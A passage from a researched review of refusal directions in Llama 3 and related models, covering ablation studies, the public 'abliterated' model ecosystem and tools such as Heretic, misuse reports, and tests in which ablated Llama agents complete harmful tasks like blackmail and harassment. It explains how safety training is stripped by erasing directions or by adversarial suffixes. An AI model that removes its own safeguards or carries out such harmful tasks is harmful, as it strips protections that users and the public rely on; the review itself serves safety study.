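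This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one independent component, but the joint test was on Gemma, not Llama 3. The search also used the same target answers for every direction, and the researchers generated the harmful answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Gradient descent could also find directions that change the model's behaviour when someone alters them but play no part in its normal operation. To check, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as erasing that direction did. Text alone can therefore move the model along this direction, although the suffixes did not resemble ordinary text.

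### Several related directions

Piras and colleagues doubt that the directions should be perpendicular. They suspected that the activations for harmful requests form a curved or spread-out cloud, which a single average describes poorly. They fitted a self-organising map, a grid of 16 points spread over the cloud with neighbouring points kept close together. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from each point gave 16 directions, many of them similar but not identical.

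On Llama 3 8B, erasing two of these directions gave a success rate of 82.4%, and erasing six or seven gave 88.1%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 7.5% with two directions erased to 59.1% with seven, and the activations for harmful requests moved closer together and closer to those for harmless ones.

The jump from 15.1% to 82.4% on Llama 3 does not separate the benefit of a second direction from the benefit of a longer search. Piras and colleagues chose their combinations through at least 128 trials scored by attack success, but they picked the single direction by a simpler rule and report no such search for the best one among the 16. Wollschläger and colleagues got 79.7% with one direction, though on different prompts and with a different judge, which suggests that the search accounts for much of the difference. The steady rise on Llama 2 is stronger evidence that one direction is too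 few, because every step there used the same kind of search.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training changes a model by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and comparing its activations before and after. They broke down the change at each layer into perpendicular directions and ranked them by size. In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusals well, and erasing it at one of those layers completely removed the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse.

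The smaller directions responded more to the form of a request than to its harmfulness. One responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to weaken the dominant direction. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks, and slightly strengthened the dominant direction. A third responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with a demand for a cheerful opening, which is typical of one known jailbreak. When the researchers erased the third direction, the model stopped refusing that jailbreak but still refused the others.

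In Pan and colleagues' account, several dimensions contribute to refusal, but one dominates. They studied extra training that they had done themselves, on a dataset containing many jailbreaks, so the directions they found may not match those that Meta's training produced. Their method also misses anything the model could already recognise before the extra training.

### Different directions with similar effects

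A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected prompts for 11 categories of refusal and computed a difference-in-means direction for each. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

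Yet adding each direction had nearly the same effect. On a test set where Llama 3 8B normally refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts, ten of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. The direction from incomplete requests raised the refusal rates only to 65% and 70%.

The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that the model isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Refusals cited a lack of knowledge when the added direction came from questions the model couldn't answer, and safety when it came from unsafe requests.

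Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few recognisable features. The 11 categories shared a small core of features, and each also had features tied to its own subject or style. Adding any of the directions would activate the shared core, which would explain why they all cause refusals.

Similar effects are weaker evidence when the model refuses almost every prompt, because directions of different strength would all produce refusal rates near 100%. Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off at lower strengths, but adding a direction can only show what causes a refusal, and adding many different directions might cause one.

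Erasing the directions revealed larger differences. On Llama 3 8B, erasing the direction from any one category turned only 14% to 39% of refusals into answers, in a test pool that covered all kinds of refusal. Erasing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 69.5%. Averaging over many categories would tend to cancel what is peculiar to each and keep what they share.

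Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, gave the dispute over dimension a definition that others can test. They erase $k$ directions at once, which for perpendicular directions $\hat{r}_1, \dots, \hat{r}_k$ means

$$x' = x - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat{r}_j\,\hat{r}_j^{\top}x$$

and score the share of answers that change as intended and remain coherent. They also score the effect of adding the directions. If both scores rise until $k$ reaches some number $t$ and then level off, the behaviour has a steering dimensionality of $t$.

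The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. In both models, one direction had nearly as much effect on refusals of harmful requests as several. They obtained directions in three ways, two of which worked on Llama. The one that failed, principal component analysis, first subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. That average is the usual refusal direction, so the failure isn't surprising.

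Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Even five directions computed from these refusals could not reliably control this behaviour. On Llama, erasing either these directions or the direction for safety refusals had little effect. An edited Llama model that answers dangerous questions might therefore still refuse when instructed to.

Steering dimensionality measures how many directions a researcher needs to control a behaviour. A model could represent refusal in five dimensions and still score one if erasing a single direction stopped it from refusing. Young (2026) likewise points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that a representation with many dimensions does not show that a researcher must remove many directions.

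*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that the best single direction predicted whether the model would refuse with a score of 0.727, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using more directions improved the prediction, which suggests that the signal is spread across several directions. The sample had only 70 cases, too few to estimate how many dimensions the signal occupies.

### Harmfulness and refusal

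These studies do not establish what the direction represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that follow it. When they left out the marker tokens, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on the model's processing of the marker tokens.

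The researchers then examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they had answered and harmless requests they had refused. They compared a model's activations for these requests with two averages, one for harmful requests it had refused and one for harmless requests it had answered. At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests were closer to the harmful average and those for harmless requests to the harmless average, so they reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last marker token, the activations for refused requests were closer to the refused average and those for answered requests to the answered average, so they reflected the model's decision.

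Each position gave its own difference-in-means direction. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 8B refuse them. Refusal rates peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. Because both directions cause refusals, measuring refusals alone can't show that they represent different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a word used to refuse. A change that made the model represent the request as harmful should switch its answer to "Certainly", while a change that only made it more likely to refuse should leave its answer at "No".

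On Qwen 2, adding the harmfulness direction switched the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" even for harmless requests. This is hard to explain if the refusal direction represents harm, because subtracting it should then have made "No" more likely. The direction behaves more like a general tendency to decline or agree.

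Despite this result, the refusal direction may still contain information about harm, because a stronger push towards "No" could hide a small change in perceived harm. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since any large enough disturbance might change a one-word answer. Zhao and colleagues report similar results on their other models, but their detailed demonstration uses Qwen.

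Joad and colleagues took the direction they erased in Llama 3 8B from the first marker token after the request, which lies between the two positions that Zhao and colleagues compared. That direction could therefore mix harmfulness with refusal. Whether it does may also depend on the layer. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a defence based on linking harmfulness and refusal, reports that their directions in Llama 3.1 8B differ most in the late layers.

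### What a model that no longer refuses may still recognise

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it can stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed. Developers might be able to use this measure to detect harmful requests.

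The refusal signal also hardly changed. Ablation may therefore stop refusals by erasing the signal, and fine-tuning by teaching the model to answer despite it. A fine-tuned model could then still contain most of what it needs to refuse.

It is less certain that the model's representation of harmfulness also survives ablation. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so erasing the refusal direction would leave the harmfulness direction with $\sqrt{1 - 0.1^2}$, or 99.5%, of its length. But Wollschläger and colleagues showed that erasing one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so someone would have to measure the harmfulness representation in an ablated Llama 3 to be sure.

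### What holds for Llama 3

Erasing one direction is enough to remove most refusals of harmful requests. Several groups have shown this on the 8B model, and the low figure from Piras and colleagues is probably due to a poor choice of direction. Erasing one direction does not remove every kind of refusal, as the tests with incomplete requests and instructions to refuse show.

Llama 3 represents refusal in more than one dimension. The 8B model has cones of effective directions, and different kinds of refusal have their own directions with a shared core. It is still unclear whether Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests depend on several independent mechanisms or on one that researchers can disrupt in many ways. Erasing independent directions together, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on Gemma, would help to settle this.

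The claim that the direction means "refuse" rather than "harmful" is plausible but less secure, because the best evidence comes from Qwen and from a direction taken at the last marker token. A more direct check would be to repeat the "Certainly" or "No" test on Llama 3 with the exact direction that Arditi and colleagues erased.

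## "Abliterated" models made and shared by the public

Hobbyists were already using the refusal direction while researchers were still working out what it represents. A user called FailSpy edited Llama 3 70B and shared the result on Hugging Face, the main website for open-weight models. Volkov, who considered it a high-quality jailbreak, counted 20 days between Meta's release of the original model and FailSpy's version. That dates the edited model to around 8 May 2024, less than two weeks after Arditi and colleagues described the method in their forum post and more than a month before they published their paper.

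The word "abliteration" combines "ablate" and "obliterated", according to Featherless AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. The term distinguished abliterated models from "uncensored" ones, which developers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. Many people now use "uncensored" more loosely, for any model that answers nearly everything. Some include base models that nobody trained to refuse, which makes the published counts hard to compare.

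### Labonne's model and its lost quality

Labonne (2024) brought the method to a wider audience on 13 June with a public tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. He adapted code from FailSpy, who had adapted it from Arditi and colleagues. The tutorial appeared less than seven weeks after the research post on the method.

Labonne edited Daredevil-8B, a model made by merging the weights of several Llama 3 8B variants. Daredevil-8B had the highest MMLU score of any 8B model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. After the edit, it no longer refused his test requests, but it scored lower on every benchmark in the two suites he ran. He then gave it a round of preference training, which took about 40 GPU-hours and recovered most of the lost performance, except on the maths problems in GSM8K.

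Arditi and colleagues measured losses in knowledge and maths on Llama 3 8B that were small enough to be due to chance, but a fall on every benchmark is harder to attribute to chance.

The choice of direction may explain part of the difference. Labonne chose his by reading the edited model's answers to four harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues also rejected any direction whose removal changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Without that check, it is easy to pick a direction that carries other information the model needs.

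The starting model may matter too. A merge that tops a leaderboard has outscored many similar merges, probably in part because it happened to get some borderline questions right. Almost any change to its weights would alter some of its answers to such questions, and more would go from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Arditi and colleagues edited Meta's own Instruct model, which had not been singled out from similar models by its leaderboard score.

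It is also unclear whether the recovery in scores means that preference training repaired the damage. Such training can raise the scores of an unedited model, and Labonne did not give the original merge the same training for comparison. The edited model may have learned something new while the damage remained. Labonne suggested that the training data needed more maths examples to improve the maths result, which fits either reading.

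Later tests suggest that the details of the edit are a major cause of the damage. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one automated tool cut the score of Yi 1.5 9B, a Chinese model, on the GSM8K maths test by 18.8 points, to 52.1%. The same model scored 72.4% after editing with a different tool, slightly above the original, so removing refusals did not have to damage its maths.

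Maths may suffer most because one mistake can spoil a long answer. Suppose a problem takes six steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If the edit lowers that to 97%, the share of problems it solves falls by 11 points:

$$0.99^6 \approx 0.94 \qquad\qquad 0.97^6 \approx 0.83$$

Answering a multiple-choice question on MMLU takes only one choice, so the same damage might lower the score by about two points. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on abliterated models, but it fits Labonne's result and the losses Volkov measured after fine-tuning.

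### Counting the models

Hobbyists and small developers have since published thousands of models with few or no refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and mapped which other models and datasets each one came from. These links help when a model's page does not mention refusals, because a model whose listed training set is full of harmful answers probably refuses very little. A classifier using the links and a set of labelled examples identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025.

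Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of these models and concluded that all 84 were uncensored, although the models still refused about 31% of the prompts on average. The 12 models made by abliteration refused 32%, compared with 87% for the models they came from. Arditi and colleagues had cut refusals to 1% on Llama 3 8B. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues tested different models and searched for 227 refusal phrases rather than 12, but many public edits probably remove refusals less thoroughly than researchers' edits do.

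*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories (pages on the site, each with its own files) by September 2025, using a keyword search and filtering rules. The keywords included "roleplay", so the count may include models that still refuse harmful requests.

The latest count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs. Analysts collected 17,727 candidate repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 rejected 30% and kept 12,360: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets. The analysts did not check a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

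| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | To July 2025 | To September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Method | Links between models and datasets | Keywords and filtering rules | Keywords, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 (75%) | More than half use a format suited to home computers | 8,164 (66%) |
| Llama | 53% of those with configuration files | 51% | About 30% |

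Most of the models in these totals are compressed copies, which store the same weights with fewer bits, as QLoRA does, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but one producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 copies, and the remaining originals average fewer than two each. The count of 3,471 originals also overstates the variety, since several makers can edit the same Meta model and each publish the result as an original.

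Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, but had no figures for 837 of the repositories. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Much of the gap probably comes from Lin and colleagues' broader definition, which covers any model without proper safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list, with 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no refusals to remove. The top ten models account for nearly half of all the downloads.

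These download totals don't measure the number of users. Someone who runs a model on a series of rented cloud servers may download it again each time, so one person can account for many downloads. But a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face has no record of copies that people get elsewhere. The totals are still useful for judging scale. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model that still has its safety training, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all of Sokhansanj's repositories together.

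### Automation and faster growth

In mid-2025 abliteration was still less common than other methods. Lin and colleagues identified 548 abliterated models, not counting compressed copies, and 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning. An NPR report from May 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. By then they outnumbered the models made in other ways, according to researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. The 6,000 probably includes compressed copies, so comparing it with the 548 would exaggerate the growth.

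Part of the increase came from automation. Until late 2025, makers needed some understanding of how a model works internally. Then the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that carries out the whole process. 10a Labs found that makers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and about 338 per month after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

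Heretic accounts for a little over half of the new models, or about 180 a month. The rest, more than 150 a month, are still well above the earlier rate. Some of their makers may have used Heretic without mentioning it, since a fifth of all the originals have nothing to show which method was used. Otherwise, something else also increased production, perhaps a larger choice of models to edit.

On GitHub, a site for sharing software, the number of new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs attributes it to software that made models easier to install. Plenty of uncensored models were already available by then, but developers had lacked a convenient way to run them.

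### How much of this is Llama 3

None of the three counts separates Llama 3 from other versions of Llama. The 53% from Lin and colleagues is 2,820 of the 5,294 models with configuration files, which record a model's design. It covers the Llama architecture, which other developers have also used, including the company behind the Yi models. Sokhansanj's 51% combines Llama 1, 2 and 3, and it may also include other developers' models because he assigned models to families partly by tags.

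10a Labs tried to trace each model to the company that made the original. It attributes 57% of the models to Western companies and 52% of those to Meta, which gives Llama a share of

$$0.57 \times 0.52 \approx 0.30$$

The same calculation gives about 30% for Alibaba's Qwen. The 10a Labs count starts in January 2024, so it misses the many Llama 2 models from 2023, and it continues into 2026, when Qwen had become more popular. Both differences would lower Llama's share compared with the earlier counts.

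Sokhansanj's figures on size allow a rough estimate of Llama 3's share. The most common size in his data is 8.1 billion parameters, at around 1,750 repositories. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are very close to that size, while Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are smaller. Qwen 3 also comes in an 8B version, but Sokhansanj found only 429 uncensored Qwen 3 models of all sizes. If Llama accounts for most of the rest, the two 8B versions make up roughly 1,300 repositories, or 15% of his total. The 70B models would add to that.

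Llama's share of new models has almost certainly fallen. According to 10a Labs, 1% of new uncensored repositories were built on Chinese models in early 2024, and 55% were in the second quarter of 2025. Llama can therefore have supplied at most 45% in that quarter. The Chinese share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and that Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

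10a Labs concludes that makers of abliterated models turned to Qwen because it was widely used. Meta has also released no new Llama models since April 2025, and hobbyists generally want to edit recent models. The shift to Qwen therefore does not show that Llama became harder to edit.

### What makers and users want

Labonne accepts that refusals are "crucial for preventing misuse" but objects that they make Llama 3 less flexible and responsive. Meta had partly conceded the point by training Llama 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests than Llama 2. People who write about crime, medicine or computer security will probably still get refusals they consider pointless, and a company's general policy can't account for each user's reasons for asking.

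Weidmann's objection is political and concerns who should set the rules. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He compares a language model to a search engine, and argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He says little about people using models to hurt others, beyond remarking that criminals use tools as everyone else does.

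Others have professional reasons. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said police could use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Researchers also need models that answer harmful requests so they can study what an attacker could get from them.

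The models' pages suggest that fiction and sex are more common purposes. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions for keywords and found 3,446 models advertised for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play and 2,369 for storytelling of the same kind. Offensive cybersecurity came up in 413 descriptions and medical advice or anatomy in 390. The largest category was general uncensored content, with 5,056 models, though a model can appear in several categories. The makers wrote these descriptions, and people may use the models differently.

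Some uses of the technique have nothing to do with harmful requests. FailSpy also used it to make a version of Llama 3 that answers everything in a melancholy tone.

### Documented uses and misuses

People can run these models offline on their own computers, so Meta and other developers have no record of what users ask. The available evidence of how the models are used comes from applications, advertisements and forum posts, which show only what people chose to make public.

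10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%. The analysts classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They classified all the others as ambiguous, even programs that summarise documents.

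Lin and colleagues got a very different result when two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications. The reviewers judged most to be benign and only 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for explicit role-play or storytelling. The two teams searched in different ways and at different times, but they also disagree about what "malicious" means. Neither percentage measures how many of these applications help criminals.

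Most of the GitHub projects also seem to have a small following. Users give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

Commercial services reach more people. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran uncensored models, of which 37 offered explicit role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One of the role-play services ran an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3 8B under its own name, which concealed the model's origin. The service had over 14,000 active users, according to figures on its discussion server, though the researchers found only 183 accounts that mentioned paying. Journalists had reported that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Its operators banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users found ways around the rules.

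This is the most concrete case of harm involving a modified Llama 3 in these studies. The model was fine-tuned, not abliterated, so the case supports a concern about removing refusals in general rather than about abliteration in particular.

There is less evidence from criminal forums. Lin and colleagues found that 32 of 16,106 listings from three underground forums involved uncensored models. About 20 advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build a cheap alternative to commercial criminal chatbots. The researchers searched for the names of particular models, so they would have missed sellers who did not name their model.

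NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. It also reports that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted AI to make scam calls was advised to try Heretic. Both are unverified statements by anonymous people, and neither shows that a model's answers were correct or that anyone acted on them.

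Hunter worries more about models encouraging users than about the information they provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models responded to talk of building a bomb by cheerfully praising the idea, and he fears the effect on someone with no other social contact. Counting refusals would not detect this, because any answer that complies is scored the same regardless of its tone.

US politicians have begun to pay attention. In April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of Congress in private. The House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), warns that extremists are "increasingly turning to" such models. The public evidence for a trend is mainly anecdotal, though the warning may be right. NCITE (2026) held another demonstration on Capitol Hill shortly before the anniversary of the 11 September attacks.

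### What the platforms have done

Hugging Face's rules focus more on harmful content than on whether models refuse requests. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the site's current policy, Hugging Face bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that others use their models to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts.

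Lin and colleagues consider uploading uncensored models a violation of this policy. Hugging Face evidently does not remove models just for being abliterated, since thousands have the word in their names or descriptions. The researchers found that moderators acted mainly on user reports and did not look for such models themselves. In the *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face staff acknowledge that openness means less control over risk, and that models are hard to moderate because their output can vary so much.

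Lin and colleagues report that 1,916 of the 11,598 models, or 16.5%, had a "not for all audiences" label, which they interpret as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged the models for breaking its rules. But ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* describes the label as something that uploaders can add themselves, after which visitors have to click through a warning to see the page. Some uploaders may have been labelling adult content as the site asks, so the 16.5% doesn't measure enforcement.

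Outsiders have criticised how the site enforces its rules. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, mentions in *Hugging Face* reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual or adult material, although the company says it removes models that break its policies. AI Forensics monitored popular image tools on the site for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) and found that 73% of requests were sexual, most of them attempts to undress or sexualise a person. Image tools raise different problems from language models, but a company that struggles to police them is probably not examining thousands of edited chatbots.

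Removing models would have a limited effect. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. The analysts do not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it, but they write that copies of its models remain available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the 11,598 models they studied on at least one of five other hosting sites. When they told the sites, two, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

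10a Labs considers the people who make compressed copies the main bottleneck in the supply, because three accounts produced 52% of those copies. Action against those accounts would affect more models than action against the same number of original makers, most of whom have published only one model. The effect might not last, because compressing a model is routine and largely automated. The same accounts also convert ordinary models for people with no interest in removing refusals. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic available if sites such as Hugging Face start taking abliterated models down.

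## What the modified models could do that the originals could not

Downloads and forum posts show that people use models with refusals removed, but not how much more those models let them do. To cause harm, a model must be willing to try what the prompt asks and able to do it. Safety training and the edits that undo it mostly affect willingness. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, erasing the refusal direction cut refusals from 99% to 2% but lowered the MMLU score only from 68.5% to 68.0%, according to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025).

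A fall in refusals doesn't measure added danger, because removing refusals adds no danger on tasks the model can't do and little on tasks the original would already have done.

### Willing models that still fail

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated willingness from ability by editing three sizes of Qwen 2.5 Coder, a family of programming models. The researchers wanted examples of flawed code for training software that detects security holes, so they asked the models to put a common database flaw into safe programs. The original 14B model refused every time, while the 3B almost never refused. After abliteration, refusals were at or near zero in all three sizes. The 14B then succeeded in 88% to 97% of cases and the 7B in about 90%, but the 3B in only 25% to 48%.

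The edit made the 14B model, which had never helped with this task, help nearly every time. The 3B model had hardly any refusals to remove, and most of its attempts failed anyway. Carleo and colleagues checked the programs with three automatic detectors, and two of the researchers then read every program a detector flagged. Checking the programs this way is a much stricter test than looking for refusal phrases, but putting a known flaw into a program is far easier than breaking into a real system.

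Getting round a refusal can also make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions about maths and biology, for which they knew the right answers. They then tried eight ways of overcoming the refusals and compared the models' accuracy with that of the originals:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

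Accuracy after a jailbreak counts only the questions that the model answered. The loss of accuracy, or jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among methods that overcame refusals about equally well. A jailbroken model can therefore answer nearly every question and get most of the answers wrong. Most of these methods changed the prompt rather than the weights, so the largest losses are weak evidence about ablation, which barely affected Llama 3's scores on most benchmarks.

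### Llama 3 as an agent

A model running as an agent can carry out tasks as well as give advice. Software gives the model a set of tools, returns the result of each use, and lets it continue until it gives a final answer. Lermen began testing edited Llama 3 models as agents soon after their release, using 15 harmful and 20 harmless tasks. He found that even the unedited models would carry out many of the harmful tasks.

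*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) extended the test to Llama 3.1, with 28 harmful and 24 harmless tasks. The agents could search and browse the web, read files, and send simulated emails and simulated cryptocurrency payments. The harmful tasks covered deception, blackmail, harassment, misinformation, privacy violations, illegal purchases and violence.

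| Llama 3.1 model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B original | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| 8B ablated | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| 70B original | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| 70B ablated | 26 | 0 | 19 |

The original 70B completed 64% of the harmful tasks as an agent. But when asked for advice on the same tasks in an ordinary chat, the 8B, 70B and 405B models each refused all 28 requests. Meta's training had apparently taught the models to refuse in conversation, but much of this did not carry over to using tools. Ablation enabled the agents to complete eight more tasks, far fewer than the 28 that the chat refusals might suggest.

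The baseline of 18 may be higher than it would be in normal use, because every run had a system prompt telling the model that no rules applied to it. But the chats had the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't explain why the models refused in chat and not as agents.

The paper is inconsistent about the 8B. According to a figure caption, the original refused most of the harmful tasks, but in the text and the full results it completed 18 and refused only three. If the full results are right, the loss of three refusals can't by itself explain why the modified model completed eight more tasks. Lermen and colleagues looked only at final outputs, so some of the other failures may have been refusals partway through a task. Chance may also have contributed. The 70B's results are easier to explain, since the modified model refused seven fewer tasks and completed eight more.

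Both ablated models completed fewer harmless tasks than the originals, by two and three tasks. These drops are small enough to be chance, and the results are no evidence that ablation made the agents more skilled.

An agent could also complete a task without causing harm. For some tasks, the software checked whether a simulated payment had arrived or whether the answer contained the right piece of information. For others, it relied on the model's own report of success. An agent could pass by sending a manipulative email, even if it would not have persuaded anyone. The tasks were short and did not test whether an agent could pursue a harmful goal over hours or days.

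### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine willingness and ability in a single score. This is the full paper behind FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*. A model's "effective dangerous capability" is its accuracy $a$ on questions about hazardous subjects multiplied by its compliance $c$, the share of dangerous requests it goes along with. The safety gap $G$ is the amount by which this score rises when someone removes the safeguards:

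$$G = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

For example, suppose a small model answers 60% of the questions correctly, and removing its safeguards raises its compliance from 5% to 90%. Its score rises from $0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ to $0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.54$, a gap of 0.51. A larger model with 80% accuracy and the same compliance rates would go from 0.04 to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. But if the larger model had complied with 40% of requests from the start, its score would have begun at 0.32 and its gap would be only 0.40, even though the modified model would be just as dangerous.

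To measure accuracy, Dombrowski and colleagues used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, and the researchers took whichever option the model assigned the highest probability, so a tendency to refuse could not lower the score. To measure compliance, they used a language model to write 1,111 open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks, and another model to judge the answers.

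The following scores come from the models' accuracy and compliance rates for biology. The fine-tuned models are the ones trained on 51 harmful examples. There is no ablated 405B model because the researchers could not make a good one.

| Llama Instruct model | Original | Ablated | Fine-tuned | Gap, ablation | Gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
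| 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 3.1 405B | 0.03 | – | 0.68 | – | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. With fine-tuning, the gap roughly doubles between the 1B and the 405B, but it narrows at 70B. This is because the original Llama 3.1 70B already complied with 39% of the biology requests and the original Llama 3.3 70B with 18%, compared with 3% or less for the other sizes. In cybersecurity, the gap after ablation was about the same for the Llama 3.1 8B (0.45) and 70B (0.44).

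The modified models' scores are a better guide to danger than the gap between their scores and the originals', since a narrow gap may only mean that the original was already compliant. The modified models' scores mostly rise with size, but not only because larger models know more. After ablation, the 1B model complied with 67% of requests and had an accuracy of 56%, while the 8B complied with 98% and had an accuracy of 74%. More than half of the growth in the ablated score between the two comes from compliance. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that knew nothing but complied with everything would still score about 0.25.

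The multiple-choice score also does not reflect damage to written answers. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples left the 8B model's biology accuracy at 73%, but lowered its rating for answers to ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%. The ablated model's rating was 92%.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on 50 examples with only safe answers, some of them explicit refusals, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from zero to 74%. A developer who customised the model for a harmless purpose could publish it without knowing that it had lost most of its refusals.

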